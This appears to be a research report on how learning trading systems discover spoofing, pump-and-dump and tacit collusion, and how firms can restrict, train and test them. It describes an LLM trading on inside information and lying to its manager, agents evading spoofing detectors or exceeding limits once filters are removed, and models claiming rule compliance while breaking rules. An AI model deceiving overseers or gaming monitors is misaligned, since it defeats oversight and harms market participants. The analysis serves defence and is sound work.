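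The Futures Industry Association raised the problem of deliberately oversized hedging orders when it commented on the CFTC's draft guidance. The CFTC answered that cancelling the rest of a partly filled order in good faith is legal, but that a partial fill does not automatically make an order legitimate. The rule's owner can check whether the sale was independent and whether the trader was willing and able to take all 200 contracts. If the trader regularly bids for 2,000 contracts to get 50, and could not afford 2,000, the good-faith explanation is much harder to believe.

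## Why a system rewarded for profit can learn to manipulate

A written rule against false orders has no effect on a learning system until engineers build it into the training or the controls. Without that, the system learns only from its reward, which in trading is usually profit. If other traders react to the orders they see, the system can increase its profit by placing orders that are never filled.

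### What a false order is worth

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) measures how the rate of market orders changes with the balance of the order book, using Nasdaq data from April 2023 for six large US companies. Market orders trade at once at the best available price. The paper calls the book buy-heavy when the best bid has more than twice as many shares as the best offer, and neutral when neither side has more than twice as many as the other. For Apple, market orders to buy arrived 0.176 times a second in a neutral book and 0.525 times a second in a buy-heavy one.

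Suppose a system has five seconds to sell 50 Apple shares. Its limit order is first in the queue at the best offer, and if nobody buys in time, it sells at the best bid, a cent lower. There are 300 shares at the best price on each side. The system can also enter a false order to buy 500 shares at the best bid, which makes the book buy-heavy. If buyers arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per second, and the first one takes all 50 shares, the chance of a sale within five seconds is $1-e^{-5\lambda}$:

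| | No false order | False order for 500 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers per second | 0.176 | 0.525 |
| Chance of selling at the best offer | 59% | 93% |
| Average gain over selling at the best bid | 29 cents | 46 cents |

The false order adds 17 cents if nobody sells to it. If somebody does, and the system has to resell the 500 shares a cent lower, it loses $5. The order is therefore profitable on average if the chance of that loss is below about 3%. The chance may well be that low, because the order waits behind 300 other shares and the system can cancel it as soon as the sale goes through. Market orders to sell also become scarcer when the book is buy-heavy. For Apple shares, they fell from 0.179 a second in a neutral book to 0.058 in a buy-heavy one.

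In this calculation, misleading buyers with the false order matters only because it raises the chance of a sale. A reward based only on profit includes no penalty for misleading them.

Placing the false order earns nothing by itself, so it may seem odd that training would reinforce it. But reinforcement learning also values an action by what it leads to:

$$Q(s,a)=r+\gamma V(s')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $V(s')$ is the total reward the system can expect from the next situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. For the false order, $r$ is zero, but the next situation is a buy-heavy book, which is worth 46 cents instead of 29. If $\gamma$ were zero, the system would have no reason to place the order, but engineers can't set $\gamma$ to zero because an ordinary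 limit order also earns nothing until it trades.

The calculation may exaggerate the gain. The arrival rates come from ordinary trading, when good news could both fill the buy side of the book and attract buyers. A false order brings no news, so it may attract fewer buyers. The gain also depends on the stock. For Tesla, the arrival rate rose only from 0.677 to 0.773 a second when the book was buy-heavy, and the average market order to buy shrank from 56 shares to 27. Traders were therefore buying fewer Tesla shares per second, so a system with many to sell would have gained little from a false bid.

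### Spoofing as the best strategy

In an early study, *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) modelled a trader who can choose between honest orders and spoofing. The trader wants to build up a portfolio of two futures contracts while prices are rising. The market is a small grid whose squares are levels of portfolio growth. An honest order moves the trader to the next square, but one square is blocked because hardly anybody is willing to trade there. A spoofing action moves the blockage to another square. The trader loses one point for most moves and gains one for reaching the target.

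The researchers then calculated the best action for every square, which a reinforcement-learning system should converge on. Spoofing was among the best actions in most squares. In one square, spoofing was the single best action because it reached the target in two steps, while honest trading took four.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers defined the spoofing actions in advance and assumed that they worked. The trader only had to choose when to use them. The researchers also say they chose this grid partly because manipulation might not be optimal in a more complex one. In a separate simulation on past index prices, spoofing earned 7.68% over 92 days and honest trading earned 6.85%, but the extra growth after each manipulative action was built into the simulation.

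In the model, spoofing disappeared when every manipulative action carried a penalty of up to 4.53 points. Making spoofing unreliable worked less well. It was still optimal in some squares even when it shifted the blockage only one time in ten. The model's penalty follows every manipulative action immediately, whereas a real fine is uncertain and may come years after the training run that produced the tactic.

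Cartea and colleagues removed the most artificial assumption, that the system has a built-in spoofing action. Their market maker can place only ordinary limit orders of different sizes at the best bid and offer. It observes its inventory (the shares it holds or owes) and whether the book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. Its reward is its expected wealth minus a penalty for holding a large inventory. It spoofs by placing a large order on one side of the book and then an order on the other. Each order is innocuous on its own, but this sequence is the best way to earn the reward.

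The researchers derived conditions for this from the model's mathematics instead of training a particular program, so the result applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy of this type. All six Nasdaq shares met the conditions for some range of inventory penalties.

The size of the penalty on inventory matters because a false order can trade by accident. A market maker with 500 shares too many could place a false bid to attract buyers, but if somebody sells to that bid, it ends up with even more shares. With a heavy penalty, the risk isn't worth taking. As the penalty falls, the market maker's best strategy includes spoofing more often. A firm could therefore make spoofing part of its system's best strategy just by relaxing a risk setting that looks unrelated to manipulation. A narrower gap between bid and offer makes spoofing less frequent, because there is less to gain from waiting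 with a limit order.

The model also produced a tactic that the usual description of spoofing leaves out, in which the market maker wants its large order to trade. If somebody sells to its large bid, it can quickly resell the shares at the best offer while the book still looks buy-heavy. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the same model, therefore treats spoofing as a special case of a wider class of tactics. In spoofing, the market maker hopes that the large order won't trade. The distinction matters in US futures markets, where the ban on spoofing requires an intent to cancel. A check that looks only for large cancelled orders would also miss cases where the large order trades.

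In the thesis, manipulation still appeared when the setup included a time limit, a trend in the share's value, several price levels and a second market maker. When the two market makers learned while trading, they came to coordinate, for instance by taking advantage of each other's false orders. If each had trained separately beforehand, they sometimes interfered with each other.

The model leaves out any adaptation by the victims, so other traders react to the ten-thousandth false order exactly as they did to the first. Real traders might learn to ignore the order book, as some did in the simulation by Wang, Hoang and colleagues. A real program might also never find the best strategy. That doubt is weaker because Byrd (2023), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, trained a simple profit-maximising agent in a simulated market and saw it discover spoofing by itself.

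### Profiting from real trades

A system can also learn to move prices with orders that it intends to trade. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, modeled a market in which a trade of $v$ shares moves the price by an amount proportional to $v^{0.1}$, so buying 20 shares at once moves the price only 1.35 times as far as buying one. A trader can buy 20 shares one at a time, pushing the price up with each purchase, then sell all 20 together near the top. This is a form of pump and dump, and it makes money as long as the extra cost of one large sale is not too high.

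The researchers trained an agent on 500 practice rounds of 21 trades each. They gave it its inventory, the time and the price, but not the formula, and required it to end each round with no shares. It learned to buy in the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last. Over 1,000 test rounds, this strategy was profitable when prices were fairly calm. At intermediate volatility, the agent beat a method that was given the form of the formula and only had to estimate the formula's settings from the same number of sample trades.

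However, the reward formula makes this result hard to interpret. As printed in the paper, it adds the price of every share the agent buys, so a purchase earns an immediate reward even if it makes no money. The researchers note that the agent's preference for buying first is consistent with this formula, and that reversing the sign reversed the direction of its trades. The agent may have ended up with a profitable pattern partly because the reward favoured buying and the rules then forced it to sell.

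Volatility also affected the agent's profits. At the highest volatility setting, which the researchers based on real prices for Microsoft shares, the agent made no statistically significant profit. Its profits became significant only when the researchers cut volatility to less than a fifth of that level.

Random price moves are less of an obstacle to learning a tactic that a system can repeat every few seconds. In the Apple example, the false order adds 17 cents to a sale. If the value of 50 shares typically changes by about $2 in five seconds, the system would need about 1,100 sales with the false order and 1,100 without it to clearly distinguish the gain from luck. That would take roughly three hours of trading in one stock, and a market simulator could get through it much faster.

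The incentive to trade at a loss is strongest when the trader has another position that gains from the price move. *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, by Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, considers an agent that also holds assets tied to a benchmark, a published price that determines what other contracts pay. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), which covers the technical side of this work, compares a manipulator that follows simple fixed rules with one trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose actions. The other traders follow simple rules and do not learn.

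The manipulator earned less from its trades but much more from the benchmark, like the system in the previous section that sold shares at a small loss just before the close. A reward that combines the two positions strongly favors this strategy.

In the simulated market, gains from the trading itself fell under manipulation, but the traders' combined gains rose because they included the manipulator's benchmark profit. This total leaves out the people on the other side of the benchmark contracts, who did not trade in this market, so it can make the manipulation look harmless or even beneficial. A firm that judges a system by the firm's total profit also leaves those people out.

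### When several systems learn together

Learning systems can also discover that it pays to stop competing. Suppose two speculators know that a $10.00 share is really worth $10.30, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price that both pay by one cent:

| What they do | Shares bought | Price paid | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1,000 each | $10.20 | $100.00 each |
| Both hold back | 750 each | $10.15 | $112.50 each |
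| One breaks ranks | 1,125 and 750 | $10.1875 | $126.56 and $84.38 |

When two traders know that a stock is underpriced, they earn more if both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. Human traders might secretly agree to limit their buying. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that learning programs can hold back without such an agreement.

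The simulated speculators have private information about a security's value and are rewarded for trading profit. They use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an estimated value, $Q$, for each action in each situation. After each trade, the program blends the new result with the old estimate, as Goldstein (2026) explained in slides for a European Central Bank forum.

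The programs reached high profits in two ways. When there was little random noise in the market, they learned price triggers. An unusually large price move suggests that one program has stopped trading cautiously, and the others respond by trading aggressively, which makes the change unprofitable. When there was a lot of noise, the programs reached high profits because of a flaw in how they learned. They stopped trading aggressively after bad results that may have been only bad luck, so they never found out that aggressive trading was profitable. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

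In both cases the market became less liquid and prices contained less information. In the table, the price rises by only 15 of the 30 cents when both speculators hold back, compared with 20 when they compete. But buying fewer shares doesn't send a false signal, so this is better described as tacit collusion than manipulative trading. None of the rules in the previous section's specification would catch it.

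A later paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), describes behavior much closer to manipulation. Its market also contains trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs with too little money to correct every wrong price. The learning speculators have a planning module that accounts for how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. When trend following was strong, they learned to buy aggressively together and create a bubble, then sell to the trend followers who had joined in. They also learned to do the reverse, pushing the price below its true value by selling and then buying from the trend followers.

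This kind of cooperation is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish whoever failed to help. The programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate set of price triggers.

The result depends on trend followers who keep losing money in the same way. Real trend followers would presumably change their strategy or run out of funds. The simulated speculators are also few and learn together, whereas real firms use different methods and replace their models at different times. That should make coordination harder, although firms that buy similar models from one supplier might behave more like the simulated speculators.

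### Language models that break trading rules

A language model that trades may break rules for a different reason, because it usually hasn't learned its behaviour from trading profits. Its maker trained it on text and to be generally useful, and the trading firm then gives it a goal in a prompt.

In the best-known example, from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, play an investment manager in a simulated firm under pressure to perform. It received a tip containing inside information, traded on it and, without being told to lie, hid the real reason from its fictional manager. Insider trading differs from manipulation because it exploits a secret instead of creating a false picture of the market, but a firm would want to prevent both.

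*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 itself formed an intent to deceive. The experimenters had supplied the role, the goal and the tempting opportunity. How often the model made the trade varied substantially with the instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging the trade. The model also generated its words partly at random, and once it had written a message that left out the tip, that message influenced what it wrote next.

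These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a measure of how GPT-4 behaves in general, but they are much less reassuring for a trading firm, which also gives its agent a role, a profit goal and many tempting opportunities. If behaviour depends so much on the wording of the instructions, somebody who rewrites a prompt to improve returns may also change how often the agent breaks the law.

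*When Agents Collude* (2026) reuses the insider-trading scenario to study such pressures. The trading decision stays the same, and the circumstances vary:

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Core | Nothing: the original insider-trading decision |
| Threat to survival | If the firm misses its target, it may lay off staff, close, or replace or delete the agent |
| High risk of detection | The agent learns that regulators are watching closely |
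| Strong refusal | The agent first rejects the tip on ethical and legal grounds, then faces the decision |
| Weak refusal | The agent first declines mainly because it might be caught, then faces the decision |

The researchers measure separately whether the agent makes the trade, whether it gives a false report and whether it keeps lying when questioned. A single score for misbehaviour would hide differences that matter to a firm, because an agent that trades illegally and admits it is much easier to catch than one that invents a respectable reason. The two refusals are useful for a similar reason. An agent that declines only because it might be caught could behave differently when it believes nobody is watching, and a firm that saw only the refusal would not know why the agent had declined.

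A reinforcement-learning system that can use a language model can also move prices with words, not just orders. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) studies such a system, which can post on social media, and argues that it could learn to run a pump and dump through its posts. The incentive is the same as with the false bid for 500 shares. If a cheerful post raises the price before the system sells, a reward based only on profit favours the post, whether or not it is true.

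### The lack of enforcement cases

No public enforcement case appears to involve manipulation that a trading system learned without anyone intending it. Coscia commissioned his program's tactics, and SEBI's accusations against Jane Street concern a trading strategy, not something a program discovered. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026), the law firm's summary of an article by four of its lawyers, cites academic studies for its examples of AI agents that found manipulative strategies on their own.

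This is weak evidence that the problem is uncommon. Cases take years to reach a verdict. Coscia was convicted four years after his trading, so on the same timetable a system that began spoofing in 2025 would lead to a verdict in 2029. An exchange's records also show which orders a firm sent, but not whether a person wrote the tactic or a program learned it. And where the law requires intent, investigators may prefer cases with an incriminating email or a programmer willing to testify.

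Two other explanations are more reassuring. Most firms seem to use machine learning mainly to make forecasts, not to choose orders, and others may have caught the behaviour in testing. Court records can't distinguish between these explanations, because a tactic caught in a firm's own simulator never reaches an exchange. Regulators could learn more by asking firms what they have found in testing.

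## Designing and training the system so that it does not manipulate

The surest way to stop a learning system from learning to spoof is to have it only forecast prices, while hand-written code places the orders. A firm that wants the system to choose orders can remove the actions that spoofing requires, or train the system with a penalty for behaviour that a detector flags as spoofing.

### Letting the model predict while other code trades

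In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, suggested using deep learning to find trading signals and more traditional, predictable algorithms to act on them. Hall understood this to be "a current practice". The main concern was predictability, since a manager remains responsible for whatever a complex model does.

The Dutch regulator, AFM, had already found a similar division of labour when it surveyed and interviewed high-frequency trading firms in 2022 for *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*. The firms' models predicted prices, mostly from the order book, and the programs that used those predictions could take only a limited range of actions. AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* reports that at four large firms, 80% to 100% of the algorithms for futures,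 shares and similar products relied on such models. AFM found no reinforcement learning, though some firms expected to use it soon. This evidence is four years old and comes from a small sample, but FMSB's 2026 review also describes AI mainly as an input to larger systems.

Suppose the model's only output is a forecast that a $10.00 share will be worth $10.02 in a minute. Hand-written code might bid a cent below the forecast, offer a cent above it, and keep at most 300 shares waiting on each side. A bad forecast puts both orders at the wrong price, but no forecast can make this code bid for 2,400 shares while it is offering shares for sale.

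Hand-written code can still spoof. Coscia's program followed rules that a programmer wrote for him. Byrd wrote another spoofing program for the simulated market in *Learning Not to Spoof*. It buys shares, then uses false bids to raise their price before selling. It earned an average of $48,627 a day, while a hand-written program without the false bids earned $517.

Sensible rules can also combine into the same sequence by accident. Suppose one rule bids for 2,000 shares when the forecast is for a rise, another sells the firm's existing shares when the price reaches a target, and a third cancels all open bids after such a sale because the sale is meant to end the trade. If the large bid pushes the price up to the target, the program sells the shares and cancels the bid. The orders then look much like Coscia's, even though nobody designed the bid as a decoy. Somebody therefore has to review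 the rules together as well as one at a time.

Tuning can reintroduce learning, because engineers often set the numbers in such code, for example the size of a bid and how long it stays open, by trying many values and keeping the most profitable. If the permitted values allow huge bids that are cancelled within half a second, the search may well select them.

Firms don't publish what they give up by keeping the model away from orders, but one simulation gives a rough idea. In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to sell 100,000 shares in a day across two simulated exchanges. Its average selling cost was 2.15 basis points relative to the starting price, compared with 2.45 for a standard program that spreads its sales according to expected trading volume. The difference is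 $30 on a $1 million order. The standard program had no price forecast, so hand-written code with a good forecast might give up less.

### Taking away the actions that spoofing needs

Spoofing depends on cancelling orders, so Byrd tested a learning agent that could not cancel its orders. Of the 1,010 other traders in the market simulator, 1,000 traded on their own estimates of the share's value, and 10 were fast traders that used the order book to predict short-term price moves.

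The restricted agent could buy a set number of shares at the going price, sell everything it held, or wait. It earned an average of $405 a day and lost money on 5% of days. An unrestricted version could also place, move and cancel bids below the best price. It learned to spoof and earned $61,764 a day.

This comparison exaggerates the cost of banning cancellation, because the restricted agent couldn't place waiting bids at all. The $61,764 figure is also an unfair benchmark, since a firm has no right to profits from spoofing.

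A complete ban would not work for a market maker. If it is bidding $9.99 and bad news cuts the share's value to $9.90, faster traders will sell to that bid, and the market maker will lose nine cents a share. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured what milder restrictions cost honest traders in another market simulator. One set of rules blocked any order that was more than twice the usual quantity at the best prices, would put the trader's orders at a third price level on one side, or would trade against the trader's own orders. It also capped the total quantity a trader could have waiting on each side, normally at twice the usual quantity. A separate limit blocked new orders from traders who had recently cancelled more than 90% of their orders.

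| Honest trader | Restriction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model making a market | Order rules and normal cap | About 15% less two-sided trading |
| Large market maker with fixed rules | Order rules, normal cap and cancellation limit | 9% less volume, no clear change in profit |
| The same market maker | Order rules and normal cap | Slightly more volume, no clear change in profit |
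| The same market maker | Order rules and a cap at half the normal level | Almost no trading and no profit |

Depending on its level, the cap either cost almost nothing or ruined the business. For Sonnet, though, the cap caused only 9 of the 89 rejections, while the limit on price levels caused 63. A firm could recover some trading by relaxing that limit, but quoting at many price levels is also how a trader layers false orders.

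Without the restrictions, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of the 30 sessions where it had received no reminder about conduct. With them, it never did, because the rules blocked every order that would have caused a self-trade. The detectors found no other kind of violation, so the drop to zero is not evidence that Sonnet had become more careful.

A program whose only job is to sell doesn't need to place buy orders. Borjigin and He allowed their agent only to sell, mainly to simplify the rule against trading with itself, but the restriction also prevents the agent from placing the false bid for 2,400 shares described in the first section. This may be the easiest restriction to adopt for a firm that uses reinforcement learning to carry out large orders. It doesn't work for a market maker, which has to quote prices for both buying and selling.

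The same agent also had to stay below 10% of each exchange's volume in any minute and could not sell far below the market price. A filter replaced any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. With the filter, the agent broke no limits and sold at a cost of 2.15 basis points. An agent without it broke 1.7 limits a day on average and sold at a cost of 2.05 basis points. The difference in cost, $10 on a $1 million order, was not statistically significant. Tightening the cap to 5% of volume raised the cost to about 3.5 basis points.

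Borjigin and He then switched off the filter partway through some runs. In one of them, the agent soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume, although its training had included penalties for exceeding the limit. It had learned to trade well with the filter on but hadn't learned to stay within the limit without it. A firm that moves such an agent to a new trading system has to move the filter too.

Restricting cancellation also doesn't prevent manipulation with real trades, such as buying in small steps and selling everything at the peak. Byrd's restricted agent couldn't do that because it could hold only a set number of shares. That limit may be just as important as the restriction on cancelling, though it gets less attention.

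### Training against a spoofing detector

Byrd also tried to let the agent keep its full range of actions and train it not to misuse them. This required a program that recognises spoofing. Byrd ran a hand-written spoofer in the simulated market with many settings, recorded every trader's orders and cancellations, and cut the records into sequences of 20 actions. Of about 2.6 million sequences, 3.2% came from the spoofer. Byrd then trained a small neural network to give each sequence a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those that looked like spoofing.

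The detector made 37 errors in a test on roughly 520,000 sequences. For each action, it used only the type (order or cancellation) and the side (buy or sell). Adding prices and sizes did not improve its accuracy.

The detector succeeded surprisingly easily, given how much the Coscia case depended on order sizes. It may have learned to recognise one program's patterns. Byrd shuffled the sequences before dividing them, so the test included sequences from the same spoofer in the same simulated market. However, the detector also gave a high average score, 0.842, to the second hand-written spoofing program and 0.000 to the honest one. It is less clear how it would score a market maker, which also cancels most of its orders.

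Byrd used the score in two ways. Reward shaping reduces the reward for a profitable sale:

$$r'=r\,(1-\Theta)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward and $\Theta$ is the detector's score for the last 20 actions. If the agent makes $100 and the score is 0.9, the reward falls to $10.

A profitable spoof therefore stays profitable unless the score is exactly 1. In Byrd's market, unrestricted trading earned about 150 times as much as trading without waiting orders. If every spoofing profit had a score of 0.9, the shaped reward would still be about 15 times as large. The score would have to exceed 0.993 before trading without waiting orders earned a higher reward. A fixed penalty could turn the reward negative, as in the grid model by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, where a large enough penalty eliminated spoofing.

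Action reranking instead changes the probability that the agent chooses each action:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{Q_a(1-\Theta_a)}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j(1-\Theta_j)}}$$

$Q_a$ is the learned value of action $a$. $\Theta_a$ is the score the agent's recent history would have if the agent took action $a$ next. The sum covers all available actions. Without the detector, the formula simply favours actions with higher values.

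Suppose there are two actions, and the detector gives the suspect one a score of 0.9 and the other a score of 0:

| Value of suspect action | Value of other action | Chance of suspect action before reranking | After reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 31% |
| 12 | 11 | 73% | Under 0.01% |
| −1 | −2 | 73% | 87% |
| −2 | 1 | 5% | 23% |

In the first row, the agent still chooses the suspect action almost a third of the time. Even a score of 1 would lower the chance only to 27%. When the suspect action has a negative value, scaling moves it closer to zero and makes the action *more* likely. Negative values are possible in Byrd's setup because every message to the exchange has a small cost, though Byrd doesn't report how often they occurred.

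The first three rows start with the same preference but end up completely different, so the effect depends on where zero falls on the scale of values. A firm could avoid this by subtracting a penalty from the value instead of scaling it. With a penalty of five times the score, the chance of the suspect action would be about 3% in each of the first three rows and below 0.1% in the last. The firm could also block any action whose score is above a threshold, though this would also block some honest ones.

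### Did the agent learn not to spoof?

Despite these weaknesses, both methods lowered the detector's scores dramatically. The last column gives the average daily result of the order-book traders, leaving out the fastest one:

| Experimental trader | Mean daily profit | Mean detector score | Result per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, honest | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
| Hand-written, spoofing | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
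| Learning, no waiting orders or cancellations | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Learning, unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learning, with reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |
| Learning, with reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned high profits without learning to spoof. They also avoided the unrestricted agent's rare but enormous losses, which Byrd suspects happened when its false bids were accidentally filled.

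But Byrd used the same detector to train the agents and to evaluate them. For these experiments, Byrd treats a high detector score as the definition of spoofing, so an agent that spoofed in a way the detector misses would count as honest. Byrd acknowledges that the method can discourage only what the detector recognises.

The other traders' losses give some reason to worry. Each order-book trader lost about $84,000 a day alongside the reranked agent, compared with about $1,700 alongside an honest one. These figures appear to be averages per trader, because otherwise the whole market's profits and losses would not add up to roughly zero. If so, the ten order-book traders together lost about $768,000 a day. The agent gained only $22,000, and most of the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the order book.

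Reranking reduced the detector score by 94% but the agent's profit by only 65%. If the profit had come only from spoofing that the detector could identify, nearly all of it should have disappeared. Most of the remaining profit therefore came from something else, which was still costly for traders who relied on the order book.

A gain from other traders' reactions does not prove manipulation. A large bid that the agent really wants to fill can also mislead a program that gives the order book too much weight. Neither honest agent in the table ever left a bid waiting, so the table does not cover this case. In Nandi and colleagues' simulator, a patient market maker gained about 11 units per session from the way prices responded to waiting orders, though this figure is quite uncertain. A scripted program that placed and cancelled false orders gained about 6.

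A fairer test would compare the guided agents with an honest market maker that leaves bids of the same size in the book. It would also grade the agents with a detector that was not used in training, and check simple measures such as how many of their large bids trade and how often they cancel bids just after a sale. Byrd recommends using several detectors together. The firm should keep at least one of them out of training so that it still has an independent check.

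The cost of the guidance is uncertain too. The $61,764 comes from an unrestricted agent that placed bids for 2,500 shares. With other bid sizes, the unrestricted agent's average profit ranged from $23,644 to $120,997, and Byrd doesn't say which size the guided agents used. Reranking therefore cost between 7% and 82% of the unrestricted profit. The guided agent earned over $21,000 a day more than the agent that could not place waiting orders, which is the more relevant comparison if the remaining profit is lawful.

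Reranking does not change the agent's learned values, so the agent may go back to spoofing if someone disconnects the detector, much as Borjigin and He's agent exceeded its limits. Reward shaping changes what the agent learns, so the agent should still avoid spoofing without a live detector. But reward shaping offers no protection in situations that did not come up in training.

### Several agents, and several kinds of manipulation

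*From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (Warlick, 2024), a student follow-up supervised by Byrd, replaced the simple learning agent with one that uses a neural network. The new agent also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, but it often found profitable strategies without spoofing. Warlick thinks the network could make better use of other patterns in the market. If so, a more capable agent may sometimes depend less on spoofing for profit, although one summer project is weak evidence.

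Detection became much harder when several agents shared their plans. One agent can place the false bid and another can make the sale, so neither agent's own record looks suspicious. With 20 agents, there are about a million possible groups to check.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes a detector beside each model to guide its behaviour, and separate detectors that examine the whole firm's orders. The design is untested. The paper also describes an experiment that took a model that had learned to disguise spoofing as market making and trained it against a detector. Eventually, the model could escape detection only through genuine market making. This approach is more encouraging than Byrd's fixed detector, because the detector can improve as the disguise does. The firm-wide detectors would still miss manipulation that doesn't use orders, such as the social media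 posts in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*.

### Teaching the rules in words

Hall also raised the possibility of training a neural network to follow the regulator's rule book. The idea is based on a method that the AI company Anthropic described in 2022, in which a language model revises its own answers to fit a written "constitution". Hall expected that each firm would have to adapt the rules to its own models and keep reinforcing those rules so that later training did not erase them.

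Putting the rules in a prompt is easier, but it doesn't reliably work. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a simulated trading account and rules such as limits on daily price moves and on reselling shares the same day. On average, the simulator rejected 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's. In an earlier trial, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a stock had risen 15.4%, well past the 10% daily limit, then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule.

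Some rejections were not entirely the models' fault, because the prompt left out a few details they needed. Astra's low rejection rate makes it look better than it was, because it placed no orders in about 42% of sessions and each of those counted as a session without rejections. In the sessions where it did trade, the rate was roughly 15%, slightly worse than Claude Fable's 13%. Astra's rate varied with the instructions, from 14.6% when the prompt described an aggressive trader to 3.2% when it described a conservative one, though the aggressive version also traded more.

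None of these rules concerned manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would spoof. It does show that a model can quote a rule correctly and break it in the same answer. Nandi and colleagues got mixed results from adding a one-sentence reminder about conduct. With no other restrictions, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions without the reminder and 2 of 30 with it, with no clear loss of trading. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that rarely traded with itself anyway, did about a fifth less two-sided trading with the reminder and showed no measurable benefit.

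Hall added that firms would have to test whether a system values compliance itself or just avoids getting caught. AFM includes the second possibility in its pessimistic scenario for the next decade, in which learning systems work out what behaviour triggers alerts. Firms can't tell the two apart by a low score from the detector used in training, because the system would score low either way.

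## Testing for manipulative behaviour before release

A firm needs a separate test before release because it cannot clear a system with the same detector that helped train it. A backtest cannot show whether spoofing would work, because spoofing depends on other traders' reactions, and the traders recorded in a backtest do not react to the system's orders.

### Why spoofing earns nothing in a backtest

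The invented system from the first section wants to sell 200 shares and enters a false order to buy 2,400 at $9.98. In a live market, other traders respond by raising their bids, and the system sells at $10.00. In a backtest, the recorded orders arrive just as they did on the day. Nobody raises a bid, so the system sells at $9.99 and the false order earns nothing. It may even lose money if the backtest lets recorded sellers trade with it. The backtest also doesn't show the harm to other traders, because they still pay the recorded price.

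The backtest's log is worth reading because it contains the 2,400-share order. But a learning system chooses each action based on its inputs. If it has learned to cancel the false order once the price rises, and the price never rises in the backtest, the log may not show the telltale sequence.

Better backtests rebuild the historical order book and let the system's orders use up shares in it. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) points out that this method captures an order's direct effect on the book but leaves everyone else's orders unchanged.

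### What a market simulator adds

In a market simulator, other traders react to the orders of the system being tested. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) describes a free simulator of the same name. One program acts as the exchange and the others act as traders, and messages between them arrive after realistic delays. The log records who sent each order, so a firm can see who lost money when its system gained.

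ABIDES can also run the same simulated day twice with a single change. Each trader has its own stream of random numbers, so the other traders get the same numbers in both runs, whatever the system under test does. If those traders behave differently in the second run, it is because the market around them changed.

Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, used ABIDES for both kinds of test. In a replay of one morning's orders, they bought twice as many shares as were available at the best offer. The price jumped, then drifted back towards its recorded path. In a simulated market of 100 traders, a large purchase moved the price to a new level, where it stayed. They couldn't say for certain which result was more realistic, because nobody can rerun a real morning's trading with the purchase added.

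That experiment used real purchases. To reveal spoofing, a simulator also needs traders who respond to orders that haven't traded. The first four kinds in this table come from Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019), in *Get Real*, and the last from Byrd's spoofing experiments:

| Simulated trader | What it looks at | Reacts to a false bid just below the best bid? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-intelligence trader | Its own rough estimate of the share's value | No |
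| Momentum trader | Recent prices | Only if the best prices move |
| Simple market maker | The best bid and offer | Only if they move |
| Belief-learning trader | Recent orders and trades | Yes |
| Order-book trader | The balance of buy and sell orders | Yes |

One of the two markets that Vyetrenko and colleagues tested contained only zero-intelligence traders. Even a blatant spoofer would look harmless there.

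### Checking the simulator

The usual check is to compare the simulator's statistics with those of a real market. Vyetrenko and colleagues list many, including how often extreme returns occur, whether volatile periods cluster, and how long orders wait before being filled or cancelled. Their more varied simulated market came closer to real data than the zero-intelligence one, but its trading was quietest at the open and the close, when real markets are busiest. In both simulated markets, successive returns were also too strongly related, so a forecasting system could make profits there that it would never earn in practice.

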